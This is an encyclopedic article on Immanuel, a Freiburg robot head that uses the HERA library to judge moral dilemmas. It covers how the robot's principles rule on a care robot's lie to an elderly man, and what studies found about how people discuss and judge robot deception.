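# Immanuel, Felix Lindner's ethical reasoning robot, and its discussions with people about lying

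## What is Immanuel, and why was it built?

Immanuel is a talking robot head that gives moral verdicts and explains them. Felix Lindner and colleagues built it at the University of Freiburg in Germany and first reported on it in 2017. When given a story in which someone could tell a useful lie, the robot can say that the principle of double effect forbids lying, "because doing so would mean to utilize a bad means". Its makers wanted answers like this, which give a verdict, the principle behind it, and the feature of the lie that violates the principle. When the robot applies utilitarianism instead, it reaches the opposite verdict on the same lie.

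Immanuel stands for Interactive Moral Machine bAsed oN mUltiple Ethical principLes. The robot reasons with HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library that checks an action against several ethical principles. As Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel explain in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017), the software takes a description of a situation and one principle, computes whether the action is permissible, and returns the conditions that the action meets or violates. The robot presents this result using stored sentence patterns and movements, rather than composing its answers freely as a chatbot would. Its makers say the movements and phrases are meant to create the impression that the robot thinks the matter over before it answers.

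### The head and its voice

*Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, a 2018 pilot study by Stellmach and Lindner, gives the most exact description of the hardware. Immanuel is a 3D-printed head built from the open InMoov design for a humanoid robot. The head and eyes move up, down, left and right, and the jaw moves up and down. A text-to-speech program called MaryTTS produces the voice and the timing of each phoneme (a single speech sound), which the team used to generate matching mouth movements automatically. For the videos in their study, Stellmach and Lindner added head and eye movements, each with a direction, a duration in milliseconds and one of five intensities. They adjusted these by feel until the performance looked and sounded natural to them.

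Immanuel is only loosely humanoid. Its makers describe no working arms, hands or legs, and no moving eyebrows or lips. Lindner and his co-authors call it a head, while the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) calls it "a robotic face and upper body". Either way, the robot has no means of carrying out its verdicts, and every dilemma it discusses is a story.

The plain face also limits what it can express. People who are unsure of what they are saying tend to move their eyebrows and smile, according to the research that Stellmach and Lindner drew on. To make Immanuel seem unsure, the two used extra eye movements, sideways turns of the head, slower speech, longer pauses and fillers such as "hm". A year later, Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues wrote in *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot* that they planned to repeat their experiment with a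 more expressive robot.

### The people behind it

Before Lindner worked on moral dilemmas, he studied how robots should behave around people. He worked at the University of Hamburg from 2009 and received his doctorate there in July 2015, with a thesis on how social robots can behave considerately in spaces they share with people. That October he became a lecturer in Freiburg, according to the University of Freiburg's *Dr. Felix Lindner*. One of his 2016 papers, which he summarizes in his list *Felix Lindner Publications*, is about whether a robot ought to intrude into one person's personal space to avoid intruding into several people's. The dilemmas that Immanuel discusses are similar but more serious, with harm to one person weighed against harm to many. In October 2019 Lindner became junior professor for explainable artificial intelligence at Ulm University. He died on 23 April 2023, according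 to Ulm University's *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Felix Lindner*.

Martin Mose Bentzen, of the Technical University of Denmark, published a paper in 2016 that applied the principle of double effect to the dilemmas of social robots. HERA's method of writing ethical principles as logical formulae draws on that paper. Bernhard Nebel, of Freiburg's Foundations of Artificial Intelligence laboratory, co-wrote the 2017 description of HERA and later worked with Lindner and Robert Mattmüller on extending ethical judgments from single actions to whole plans.

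Laura Wächter, also in Freiburg, studied how people respond to such robots. She, Lindner and Bentzen report a 2017 experiment in *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, and in 2018 she and Lindner compared how people blame companion robots across several dilemmas.

### Machine ethics, and three ways to judge an act

Immanuel belongs to machine ethics, the field that studies how to make machines behave by moral standards. Designers can often settle the moral questions while building the machine. A care robot that has no way of saying anything false, for example, is honest without reasoning about honesty. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) call such machines implicitly ethical and prefer them wherever they are adequate, because engineers can evaluate the moral choices during construction and give assurances about what the machine will do. Where the surroundings are too complex or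 unpredictable for that, they see explicit machine ethics as the only option, which means building machines that represent ethical principles and reason from them. Scheutz (2017), in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, argues that robots in human settings will have to meet people's moral expectations or risk causing harm, and adds that very few researchers on cognitive systems were working on the problem.

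The case for giving Immanuel explicit ethics is that it has to say why an act is right or wrong, and listeners can dispute its reasons once they hear them. The robot head hardly needs explicit ethics by Dennis and Slavkovik's standard, since it talks about only a handful of prepared stories and its designers could have written all the verdicts in advance.

Those grounds come from a few old positions in moral philosophy. A well-known pair of thought experiments shows how these positions differ. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, there is no switch, but somebody on a footbridge can push a large man into the trolley's path, which stops the trolley and saves the five but kills the man.

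A utilitarian judges actions only by their consequences and chooses the available action with the best total. One death is better than five, so the utilitarian throws the switch and also pushes the man. Lindner and colleagues point out that this principle takes no account of the agent's intentions or the means used, so it can permit considerable harm and immoral methods.

A deontological judgment depends on duties or the kind of act, not only on consequences. On this view, pushing the man can be wrong because it violates one of his rights, even though it saves five people. A deontologist may likewise reject a lie, whatever good it would do. The most famous defender of this position is the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who shares his first name with the robot and thought it wrong to lie even to save a life. The 2017 version of HERA contained none of Kant's principles. Lindner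 and Bentzen added one in 2018 by formalizing his rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means but always also as an end. They acknowledged that their method could not handle one of Kant's own cases.

The principle of double effect lies between the two. It allows a person to accept harm as an unintended side effect of a good action, if the good is great enough, but never to use harm as the means to the good. It therefore distinguishes the two trolley cases, even though one person dies and five are saved in both. Throwing the switch would save the five even if the side track were empty, so the death there is a side effect. On the footbridge, the rescue works only because the trolley hits the man. The robot's verdict on lying follows the same reasoning, because the lie does good only through the false belief it creates. That false belief is the "bad means" Immanuel mentions.

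### Why several principles and not one

Many builders of ethical machines choose one theory and implement it. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a robot by Vanderelst and Winfield that had three fixed laws and a "consequence engine", which evaluated the results of the robot's actions and interrupted any plan that would break a law. The survey calls the robot's moral sense extremely fragile, because it depends entirely on how the programmers set the values of outcomes, and only costly experiments can show whether they set them correctly. Lindner and colleagues had a related worry, that a machine that merely optimizes might choose an action that does considerable harm just because the final result scores best. They gave three reasons why a robot should know several philosophical views.

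A plan that passes under several ethical principles might be acceptable to more people. The team said this was likely but offered no data, and it holds only as far as the principles in the software resemble the ones people use. The team's own findings give some reason to doubt that they do, since the team concludes in the same paper that human moral reasoning "goes beyond the traditional utilitarian-deontological dichotomy".

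Disagreement between principles is also informative. When one principle permits an action and another forbids it, the robot can signal uncertainty, hesitate, and ask people what they think is right. A machine with a single theory lacks this warning sign and will answer hard cases as flatly as easy ones. But HERA has no rule for resolving such disagreements, so *Implementations in Machine Ethics* places it among hybrid systems with an "unspecified hierarchy", meaning that nobody has specified which theory takes priority. This is tolerable for a head that only talks, since it can ask the person in front of it to decide, but a robot that has to act within a second could not do so.

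The team also wanted to give robots different characters by giving them different moral views. They later tried this with a single robot head, Immanuel, which answered in a different way in each of four short videos.

Lindner and colleagues named the diversity of human moral reasoning as a key motivation for building Immanuel. They wanted to test their claim that ethical machines need several theories and not just "the right one". The robot served as a conversation partner that could state a view, defend it and draw out the views of others. The team also hoped that talking to it would help people become aware of their own moral standpoints, and reported early signs of this "for some people".

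The claim about several theories raises the questions of how people perceive a robot that makes moral judgments and how such a robot ought to reason. The 2019 paper by Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues separates these questions, and experiments can answer only the first. If people argue about lying in many different ways, a robot with a single theory will often disagree with the people around it. Whether it should adapt to them is a question for moral philosophy. A utilitarian could accept every finding about this diversity and still want a utilitarian robot.

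### Where people could see it

There is little public record of Immanuel outside experiments. Lindner and Bentzen introduced the robot in March 2017 at the Conference on Human-Robot Interaction in Vienna, in a two-page "late-breaking report", a format for work still in progress. HERA then had three principles: double effect, utilitarianism and a rule against doing harm. By the time a longer paper with Nebel appeared at a robotics conference later that year, the team had added a fourth, the Pareto principle. That paper linked to an online video of the robot. It is unclear whether the team ever took the head to a conference.

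Two more clips are on YouTube, but Stellmach and Lindner made them for an experiment. In both, Immanuel appears beside a drawing of the footbridge case and argues that it would push the man, confidently in one clip and hesitantly in the other. The 80 participants, all German speakers recruited through social media, watched one clip each. The four videos from 2019 also served as experimental material, with 200 participants from the research platform Prolific. At least 280 people therefore watched Immanuel on screen in experiments, in addition to those who talked with it face to face.

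Lindner's publication list and Ulm University's page about him mention no trade fair, museum exhibition, public talk or press report about the robot, although the university's page lists "Ethical discussions with the robotic head Immanuel" among his research interests. The code for the robot's software, HERA, is on GitHub, and students on the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* course used HERA in a hands-on session without the robot.

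## How does Immanuel decide whether a lie is permissible?

Before Immanuel can judge a story, a person has to translate it into a causal agency model, because HERA cannot work out from the story itself what is at stake. The model formally describes the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, what the agent intends, and how good or bad each action and consequence is.

In the lying dilemma that Lindner and colleagues described in 2017, a care robot works in the home of an elderly man, Mr. Smith. Its task is to get him to exercise more and eat healthy food, but he has very little motivation. The robot therefore lies to him, saying that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. The lie works, and Mr. Smith starts doing his daily exercises.

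### The story as a model

The robot has two possible actions, lying and refraining from lying, and must choose exactly one. There are four possible consequences, each either true or false, and a set of equations links them:

- false belief := lie
- motivated := false belief
- exercises := motivated
- healthy := exercises

The first line means that Mr. Smith has a false belief if and only if the robot lies. The equations may not be circular, so once the robot has picked an action, HERA can compute the consequences one after another. All four are true if the robot lies and false if it refrains.

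The next part is a set of values, which are whole numbers. The false belief gets −1, health gets +5 and ill health gets −5. Motivation and exercise have no value of their own. The last part is the robot's intention. It intends to tell the lie and for Mr. Smith to be healthy, but not for him to have a false belief.

Refraining counts as an action but appears in none of the equations, so it never causes anything. If the robot says nothing, Mr. Smith stays unhealthy, but in the model the robot's silence is not the cause. According to Lindner and Möllney in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (2019), this is how HERA distinguishes causing harm from letting it happen.

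### Three principles and three verdicts

The utilitarian principle compares only the total score of each option. Lying scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores −5, so the principle requires the robot to lie.

The Pareto principle compares options without adding up their consequences, and forbids an option only if another dominates it. One option dominates another if it keeps all the other's good consequences, adds no bad ones and is better in at least one respect. Lying brings health but adds a false belief that refraining would avoid, so neither option dominates and the robot may do either. The utilitarian and Pareto principles disagree about this lie, and Lindner and colleagues cite an experiment by Barbara Kuhnert and others in which the two principles disagreed in exactly those cases that people found morally difficult.

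The principle of double effect has five conditions, and an action must meet all of them:

1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The consequences that the act causes have a total value above zero.

The lie meets four of these conditions. Lying is neutral in itself in this model, the robot intends health and nothing bad, and the total is 4. To check the remaining condition, the one about means, HERA needs a test of causation.

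The software uses the but-for test, under which X causes Y if both occur and Y would not have occurred without X. To apply it, the software overrides the equation for X, sets X to false and recomputes everything that depends on X. Here X is Mr. Smith's false belief. Without it, the robot still lies, but Mr. Smith does not believe the lie, so he has no motivation, does no exercise and stays unhealthy. The false belief is therefore a cause of his health, which makes it a bad means to a good end, and the principle forbids the lie. In the trolley case with the switch, the same test confirms that the death on the side track is only a side effect.

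A modeller who thinks lying is wrong in itself can assign the −1 to the lie instead of the false belief. Double effect still forbids the lie, but now because the act itself is bad. The change also affects the Pareto verdict, which Lindner and colleagues do not discuss. They define dominance only by consequences, and lying no longer has a bad one, so lying dominates refraining and the robot has to lie.

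The paper is inconsistent about whether double effect permits refraining from lying. Its table marks the principle as not applicable because refraining has no direct consequences, but a later passage calls refraining permissible for much the same reason. Taken literally, the principle's five conditions rule out refraining. A robot that refrains intends no good consequence, and the total value of no consequences is zero, so refraining fails two of the conditions and the robot has no permissible option. Treating the principle as inapplicable to refraining avoids this result, but then the robot can use it only to rule out actions.

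The but-for test also fails to count an act as a cause of death if the person would have died anyway. In another of the team's dilemmas, a boat will sink unless the crew throws the heaviest person overboard. Double effect permits this because the person would otherwise have drowned with everyone else, so the throw is not a but-for cause of the death. Many people would probably find that a strange reason. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) acknowledge the general problem in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, where they give the example of someone who shoots a person already about to die of poison. By the but-for test, the shot does not cause the death. More elaborate definitions of causation exist, but the team thought its examples did not need them.

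### What drives each verdict

Changing the value of the false belief, and nothing else, shows how differently the principles use the numbers.

| Value of the false belief | Utilitarian principle | Pareto principle | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | must lie | must lie | may lie |
| −1 (the original value) | must lie | may do either | may not lie |
| −10 | may do either | may do either | may not lie |
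| −11 | may not lie | may do either | may not lie |

For a utilitarian, lying becomes wrong only when the false belief is worse than −10, because lying then scores below the −5 for refraining. That threshold depends on the team's choice not to count avoiding the false belief as a gain. In the trolley model, they gave a positive value to each death that did not happen. If they had treated the false belief in the same way, lying would become wrong once the false belief was worse than −5.

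Under double effect, a lie meets every condition if the false belief is harmless, but it is forbidden if the belief has a value of −1, the smallest whole-number harm, or worse. The Pareto principle doesn't depend on the size of the harm either, so it would treat a false belief of −1,000 like one of −1.

Leaving a consequence or an option out of the model can change the verdict. When Lindner and colleagues returned to the dilemma in 2019, they noted that their utilitarian verdict assumes no long-term harm such as a loss of trust. With the 2017 values, a loss of trust worse than −9 would make the lie wrong. They also added a third option, in which the robot reminds Mr. Smith how great life is with his grandchildren, and simply assumed that this would motivate him as well as the lie. If the reminder is added to the 2017 model, it scores 5 and the lie scores 4. The utilitarian principle, which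 had required the lie, now forbids it, as does the Pareto principle, and all three principles permit the reminder.

### From verdict to speech

Immanuel stores its sentence patterns and movements in a database and selects from them based on the principle and HERA's judgment. Movements that look thoughtful therefore don't indicate how hard the case was to compute.

Stored patterns work for a few prepared stories, but they do not provide a general way to pick out the reason for a verdict. Lindner and Möllney wrote that earlier versions of HERA could not explain their judgments "in a satisfying way". Reciting the whole logical formula would be accurate but nearly useless to a listener. Their method looks for sufficient and necessary reasons. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict, and a necessary reason is something without which the verdict would have been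 different. Where possible, the software cites a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one, because such reasons tend to be short.

The do-no-harm principle forbids any action that causes something bad. For example, it forbids the lie to Mr. Smith because the false belief is bad and the lie causes it. These two facts together guarantee the verdict, and removing either would reverse it, so the robot could cite either one. The method has a problem when an action causes two separate harms. Each harm is enough to forbid the action, so removing one does not change the verdict, and no reason is both necessary and part of a sufficient set.

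Explaining a double-effect verdict on a simple trolley case also took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer in 2019, which is far too long for a conversation. Lindner and Möllney expected better algorithms to speed this up. They were less sure that the reasons in these explanations are always the right ones to give. For example, a person who visits a friend in hospital should not explain the visit by saying that visiting causes no harm.

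### When the robot is unsure what is good

The examples so far assume that the robot has the correct value for everything. HERA can also represent uncertainty about values, by using several models and assigning a probability to each. Lindner and colleagues demonstrate this with "cake or death", a deliberately silly problem from Stuart Armstrong in which a robot can either bake three people a cake or kill them, and is uncertain which is right.

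Cakes may be good or bad, and so may deaths, which makes four models. Each starts with a probability of 0.25. The robot then sees someone praise a cake. The team assumes that the chance of seeing this is 0.8 if cakes are good and 0.2 if they are not. This gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for each of the two models in which cakes are good, and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for each of the other two. These four numbers add up to 0.50, and dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10.

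The robot calculates its confidence that baking is permissible by adding up the probabilities of the models in which its principle permits baking. Double effect permits baking whenever cakes are good, so praise for the cake raises confidence from 0.5 to 0.8. Under the utilitarian principle, confidence stays at 0.5 because the judgment depends on whether baking is better than killing, and with the values in the example, that depends entirely on whether deaths are good. It rises to 0.8 only after the robot sees someone condemn a death. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing the prediction that people who are utilitarians should find the praise for the cake less informative.

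The same calculation applies to the lie. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a false belief being harmless (0) or bad (−1), and then sees someone condemn one. Under the principle of double effect, its confidence that the lie is permissible falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Under the utilitarian principle, its confidence stays at 1 because lying has higher utility than refraining in both models.

The uncertainty discussed so far is about values. The robot's equations assume that the lie will work. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) deals with uncertain outcomes. The program it describes considers each possible outcome of an action and checks whether the choice would still be defensible in hindsight, given the odds at the time. In Mr. Smith's case, this would include judging the lie as if he had found out about it. Kolker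 and colleagues suggest that HERA could be a component of such a system because it lets users compare the verdicts of several theories, although it does not combine them.

### Who builds the model?

Lindner and colleagues list the need to build models by hand as a limitation of their approach. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* criticizes HERA for a related problem outside the laboratory: the robot cannot revise its causal model when it meets new information or a new environment. Updating the values only partly solves this, because the equations and intentions stay the same. For example, if Mr. Smith stopped caring what happened to the robot, the model would still represent him as exercising. The team hoped that robots would eventually learn causal models by watching people or talking with them.

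A deeper problem is that the way a situation is modelled can settle the moral question before any principle applies. Lindner and Möllney illustrate this with a problem in their own system, HERA. Its simplest deontological rule permits any act that is not bad in itself, so it permits pulling the lever in a trolley case, although many textbooks say that deontology forbids this. A modeller can get the textbook answer by giving the act of pulling a negative value. Lindner and Möllney conclude that moral judgment depends on how someone conceives of a situation as well as on principles. This seems right, and it means that Immanuel's verdict on lying depends partly on the person who assigned lying a value of −1.

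The best defence is that everyone can see the −1. Two people who disagree about the lie can check whether they disagree about the principle, how bad false beliefs are, or how likely a loss of trust is. Lindner and Bentzen hoped their formal work would help people have moral discussions in this way, and a robot built for discussion needs a perfect model less than one that acts.

Later work shows how hard the models are to write. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built HERA into a simulated smart home whose values change with the situation, so that being able to see matters in the evening but not at night. They realized that users would find it difficult to specify the goals of each action, so they had the software infer them from a general list. They also ask whose ethics such a system captures and who gets no say in it, a question that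 applies to the lying dilemma too, since nobody asks Mr. Smith how bad it is to deceive him.

### Adding the people affected

The 2017 model includes a false belief and a state of health but does not record whose they are. If the robot deceived Mr. Smith to improve his neighbour's health instead of his own, the numbers and all three verdicts could be the same. Lindner and colleagues identify this as a second limitation because some ethical principles depend on whether the person who bears a harm also gets something in return.

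Lindner and Bentzen's 2018 formalization of Kant's rule adds a list of people, the goals of each action, and a record of whether each action or consequence affects each person positively or negatively, but not how strongly. An action treats a person as a means if something it causes affects that person and helps bring about a goal. It treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. The action is permissible if it also treats as an end everyone it treats as a means. A stricter version counts people as means whenever a direct consequence of the action affects them at all.

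In one of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice on a false promise to repay her, intending to keep the money. The rule forbids this, because Bob uses Alice and his goal harms her. The rule also forbids giving Alice flowers purely to make a third person happy, even though everyone is pleased. But it permits a man to have his leg amputated to save his own life, because he is the one who benefits. Lindner and Bentzen point out that the principle of double effect, strictly applied, never allows harm as a means.

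The lie to Mr. Smith has the same structure as the amputation. The false belief affects him badly and serves as a means to the goal, but the goal is his own health, so he is also an end. The Kantian rule in HERA therefore permits the lie that double effect forbids. Lindner and Bentzen also add a tie-breaker, under which the agent chooses the permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. This would favor lying over refraining, which is awkward because Kant himself took a strict view of lying. Lindner and Bentzen say they aimed to contribute to machine ethics, not to get Kant exactly right, and they formalized only one of his formulations. They left out another, which concerns whether one could want the reasoning behind an action to become a universal law.

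*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), which takes up that universal-law formulation, objects that Lindner and Bentzen's rule rests on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". The objection has force, because someone still has to decide by hand whether a lie affects Mr. Smith for better or worse. In his case, though, it doesn't matter whether the false belief is marked as good or bad for him, since the rule depends only on whether the belief affects him. The result does depend on whether the goal, his health, is marked as good for him, but few would dispute that it is.

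There is no documented case of Immanuel using the Kantian rule. Lindner and Bentzen added it to the HERA library and demonstrated it in a short Python session, and the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session* lists it among the library's principles. When Immanuel gave a "deontological" answer in the 2019 videos, it used the simpler rule that an act must not be bad in itself, which does forbid the lie. The Kantian rule did run in a simulated smart home built by Dennis and colleagues. The home would switch on a games console to keep noisy children quiet while a parent wrapped their Christmas presents, but not while the parent watched television.

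## What happened when people discussed lying with Immanuel?

Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen presented their experiment at RO-MAN, a conference on communication between robots and people, held in Lisbon from 28 August to 1 September 2017. Participants talked with Immanuel about whether lying was permissible in a particular situation. The paper's abstract differs slightly between the Technical University of Denmark's research database and the website of IEEE, the engineering association that published the proceedings.

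### The conversation

Immanuel began by expressing doubt about whether the lie was acceptable. It then argued against whatever the participant thought, and ended by asking the participant to give reasons. Lindner and colleagues give the same three steps in both abstracts.

The second step requires a robot that can argue either side, because it has to object whether the participant approves of the lie or rejects it. HERA is well suited to this. In the case of Mr. Smith, the utilitarian principle requires the lie and double effect forbids it, so one of them will always contradict the participant. It is unclear from the abstracts which principles the robot cited, but its stated opinion depended on which side the participant took. A person who did this in a discussion about honesty would be playing devil's advocate, and should probably admit it afterwards. The abstracts don't mention whether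 the team told participants that Immanuel had done this.

To contradict people, the robot also needs a way to register their opinions. It might have recognized their speech, or an experimenter might have listened and chosen its replies, as is common in research on talking robots. It is unclear from the abstracts which method was used and how much of the dialogue the team scripted. These details matter a great deal for judging Immanuel as technology, but less for judging the participants' reactions, provided they believed they were talking to a robot.

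In their 2019 paper, Lindner and colleagues call this experiment and a later one "more open" than the usual studies of robots and moral dilemmas, which ask people to pick one of two outcomes or to assign blame. In the face-to-face conversations, people could also explain why they were unsure.

The lie was very probably the one to Mr. Smith. Both abstracts mention only "a given situation", but two later papers from the Freiburg group attribute the lying dilemma to this study. The exact wording is less certain, because the team published two versions of the story. In the 2019 version, unlike the 2017 one, Mr. Smith is sick, the lie is that the robot's employer will fire it, and the robot has only considered telling the lie. The lie has already succeeded in the 2017 version, so only people who heard the 2019 version could reasonably object that it might fail.

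### What the team found

Participants who tended more toward utilitarian judgments were initially more certain of their view than those who tended more toward deontological judgments, but this difference disappeared by the end of the dialogue. Both groups included people who defended lying and people who argued against it.

The abstracts don't give the number of participants, how the team recruited them, how it measured moral tendency and certainty, or any statistics. This makes it hard to interpret the word "vanish" in the result about certainty. The two groups may have ended up equally certain, or they may still have differed, but not by a statistically significant amount. In a small sample, even a fairly large difference can fail to reach significance.

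The abstracts also differ about the purpose of the study. In the Danish version, the team wanted to evaluate people's acceptance of Immanuel, while in Lindner and colleagues' IEEE version the aim was to evaluate its "perceived morality". These can differ, since someone could think the robot moral and still not want its advice. Neither abstract includes a result for either measure. All the reported findings are about the participants' certainty and arguments.

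The finding that both groups argued on both sides is the more reliable one, because it doesn't depend on a precise measurement. A few people from each group on each side are enough to show that a person's general moral tendency doesn't determine what they think about a particular lie.

This could happen in different ways. For example, a utilitarian might reject the lie because it could damage trust, while a deontologist might think that a care robot's duty to protect its patient's health outweighs its duty to be honest. These are illustrations, not arguments that the team recorded. The deontologist's argument would be hard to represent in HERA, since none of the principles in the 2017 software weighs one duty against another.

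In the IEEE abstract, the team concludes that social robots need "more fine-grained representations of moral reasons". This follows from the finding, which is also a reason not to rely on the names of moral theories to predict what people will think. A robot can't predict from a user's broadly utilitarian views whether that user would approve of the lie, or which argument might change the user's mind.

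Some participants in the team's face-to-face studies would not choose between the two options. In 2019, Lindner and colleagues recalled people who thought neither option was morally better, because it did not matter what the protagonist decided, a response the team called fatalistic. Other people suggested options that the story had not mentioned, which the team called creative. Their one example comes from a version of the trolley case set in a coal mine, where one participant hoped somebody could warn the miner on the side track in time. The 2019 paper discusses the lying study and the later one together, so it is unclear how many people, if any, answered the lying dilemma in these ways.

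### Why did the difference in certainty disappear?

The abstracts describe only the difference between the groups, not how either group changed. The utilitarian-leaning participants could have become less certain, the deontological-leaning ones could have become more certain, or both. The conversation may have made people reflect, with the more confident participants hearing an objection, thinking again and becoming less sure. But if only the deontological-leaning participants changed, arguing with the robot made them surer of themselves.

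The robot's initial doubt may have suggested that the question was hard. Its disagreement may have lowered people's confidence, especially if they had started out very confident. By contrast, the request for a justification may have strengthened their views, since defending a view aloud can make a person more committed to it.

People may also have reported more doubt after hearing the robot's objection without becoming less confident. A participant might feel that claiming complete certainty would look stubborn, and so express some doubt out of politeness.

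Regression to the mean is a further problem when certainty is measured more than once. If the utilitarian-leaning participants seemed more certain at the start partly by chance, a second measurement would probably show a smaller difference between the groups, even without any discussion in between. This is a particular risk in small samples and when researchers notice a difference only after collecting the data. The abstracts contain no prediction about which group would be more certain.

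A control group would help to separate these explanations, but neither abstract mentions one. For example, some participants could have talked to a version of Immanuel that agreed with them, and others could have written down their reasons without meeting a robot. A third group could have just rated their certainty twice. If the difference had vanished in that group too, the conversation would not be needed to explain the change.

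The lying dilemma was at least a sensible choice for an experiment on how certainty changes. Stellmach and Lindner later used the footbridge case, in which 66 of their 80 participants said they would not push the man. They suggested the lying dilemma for future studies because its answer is less obvious, so people might listen more carefully and be more open to other views.

### Did the robot help people understand their own views?

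In their 2017 paper on HERA, Lindner and colleagues reported early signs that the robot made "some people" more aware of their moral standpoints. They dropped the limit to some people in the conclusion, where they wrote that their research "shows that humans can profit from discussions with a robot about moral dilemmas".

Both passages cite the two-page report that introduced Immanuel in March 2017, although the RO-MAN study would be the expected source. The report's abstract, which Lindner reproduces in his publication list, describes the software and the prototype and states that the robot "will be used" for research on joint moral reasoning. It mentions no completed experiment. The HERA paper cites the RO-MAN study elsewhere, for the aim of understanding the diversity of people's ethical reasoning. The team may have cited the wrong paper, or the short report may describe an early trial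 that its abstract omits. Either way, the published abstracts contain no measure of self-awareness, and a change in certainty is a poor substitute because a person can become less certain without learning anything about why they held the view.

The idea itself is plausible, and research that Stellmach and Lindner summarize gives some reason to take it seriously. Cushman and colleagues (2006) identified three principles that guide people's judgments of harm:

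- Harm caused by acting is worse than equal harm caused by not acting.
- Harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than equal harm foreseen as a side effect.
- Harm caused through physical contact is worse than equal harm without it.

People often cite the first and third principles to justify their judgments, but not the second, although it also influences what they decide. The second principle is close to the condition in double effect that forbids the lie to Mr. Smith. So when Immanuel objects that a lie uses "a bad means", it may be stating a reason that a listener already responds to but would struggle to put into words.

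The same research gives reason for caution about the arguments that Immanuel collected, because if people's stated reasons are incomplete, asking for a justification won't necessarily reveal what produced the judgment. Stellmach and Lindner also describe psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgments are mostly fast emotional reactions. If Haidt is right, some participants may have worked out their reasons only when the robot asked for them. That could still be useful, but it would be closer to forming a moral standpoint than to becoming aware of one. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to check whether people could explain their views better after the conversation than before, and whether a human partner or a written questionnaire would have helped just as much.

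### What do people think of lies told by robots?

The participants were also discussing a robot's lie with a robot, and people might not apply their usual standards to machines. Lindner and colleagues noted in the HERA paper that people may expect different moral decisions from robots than from humans.

Later research suggests that people regard a robot's lie as a real lie. In 2021, Kneer's *Can a robot lie* described an experiment with 399 participants, which found that people attribute an intention to deceive to artificial agents, call a robot's deception a lie as readily as a human's, and blame the robot as much. But Kneer deliberately studied lies that did not benefit people, whereas the lie to Mr. Smith is for his own good. The experiment therefore supports treating the robot's statement as a lie, but it does not show whether people would find this lie acceptable.

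Andres Rosero of George Mason University and colleagues studied more directly whether people find robot deception acceptable. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) reports that they asked 498 participants to read one of three stories and say whether they approved of the robot's behaviour, how deceptive it was, whether anything could justify it, and whether anyone else was responsible.

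| Kind of deception | What the robot misrepresents | Story |
|---|---|---|
| External state | A fact about the outside world | A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon |
| Hidden state | An ability that it has and conceals | A cleaning robot secretly films a visitor |
| Superficial state | An ability or feeling that it lacks | A robot moving furniture in a shop complains of pain |

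On average, participants approved of the first kind of lie and disapproved of the other two, most strongly of the secret filming. According to Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024), 58 per cent thought the first kind was justified. People who defended it tended to say that it spared the woman unnecessary pain.

The lie to Mr. Smith does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Taken literally, it is about the external world, because whether the robot goes to the junkyard or loses its job depends on what other people do. It also resembles the Alzheimer's story, because in both a care robot deceives a patient for the patient's benefit. But Cyprus Mail describes the first category as lies about something other than the robot, whereas this lie is about the robot's own future.

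The lie to Mr. Smith also works much like the false complaint of pain. In the shop, a person hears the complaint and asks someone else to take over from the robot. Mr. Smith presumably exercises because he feels sorry for the robot or doesn't want to be responsible for its fate. The robot never claims to have feelings, but the lie works best if he believes it has some. It also differs from the lie in the Alzheimer's story in that it gives Mr. Smith something to worry about, rather than sparing him distress. The 58 per cent is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many people would accept the lie to him, although only an experiment with his story could confirm that.

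The risk to the person matters too. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about a robot that helps an older adult sort pills and one that plays a game with a child. The experts applied several formal frameworks, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. When the person was doing badly at the pill-sorting task, where mistakes are dangerous, the ordinary adults were cautious about deception, and most of the frameworks also supported caution. Different moral theories can therefore agree about a case of deception, while people with similar moral leanings disagreed about one in the RO-MAN study. The details of a case seem to matter at least as much as the theory someone applies to it.

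A more recent robot discusses lying without arguing for either side. *Alice*, a character in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), talks about a friend who lied to protect someone and asks people when they think lying is acceptable, so that it can learn when a robot should lie. It runs on GPT-3.5, a language model, with about 800 words of instructions in place of HERA's causal models and formal principles. The researchers refined the instructions with four preliminary participants. Although their study is about the timing of turns in conversation and lying is just one of the topics, a robot that asks for people's views without contradicting them is close to the comparison that the RO-MAN study needed. If people discussed Mr. Smith with both kinds of robot, researchers could see whether the disagreement affected people's certainty.

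## How do people judge a machine that gives moral verdicts?

Stellmach and Lindner used their two footbridge clips to test whether people blame a hesitant robot more than a confident one for the same verdict. In one clip Immanuel said plainly that it would push the man, and in the other it said "hm, I think, I would probably, hm, push the man off the bridge". Of the 80 participants, 45 saw the confident robot and 35 the hesitant one. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much blame the robot would deserve if it really pushed the man, judged whether pushing him was wrong, and rated the robot on 24 attributes such as "honest", "scary" and "competent".

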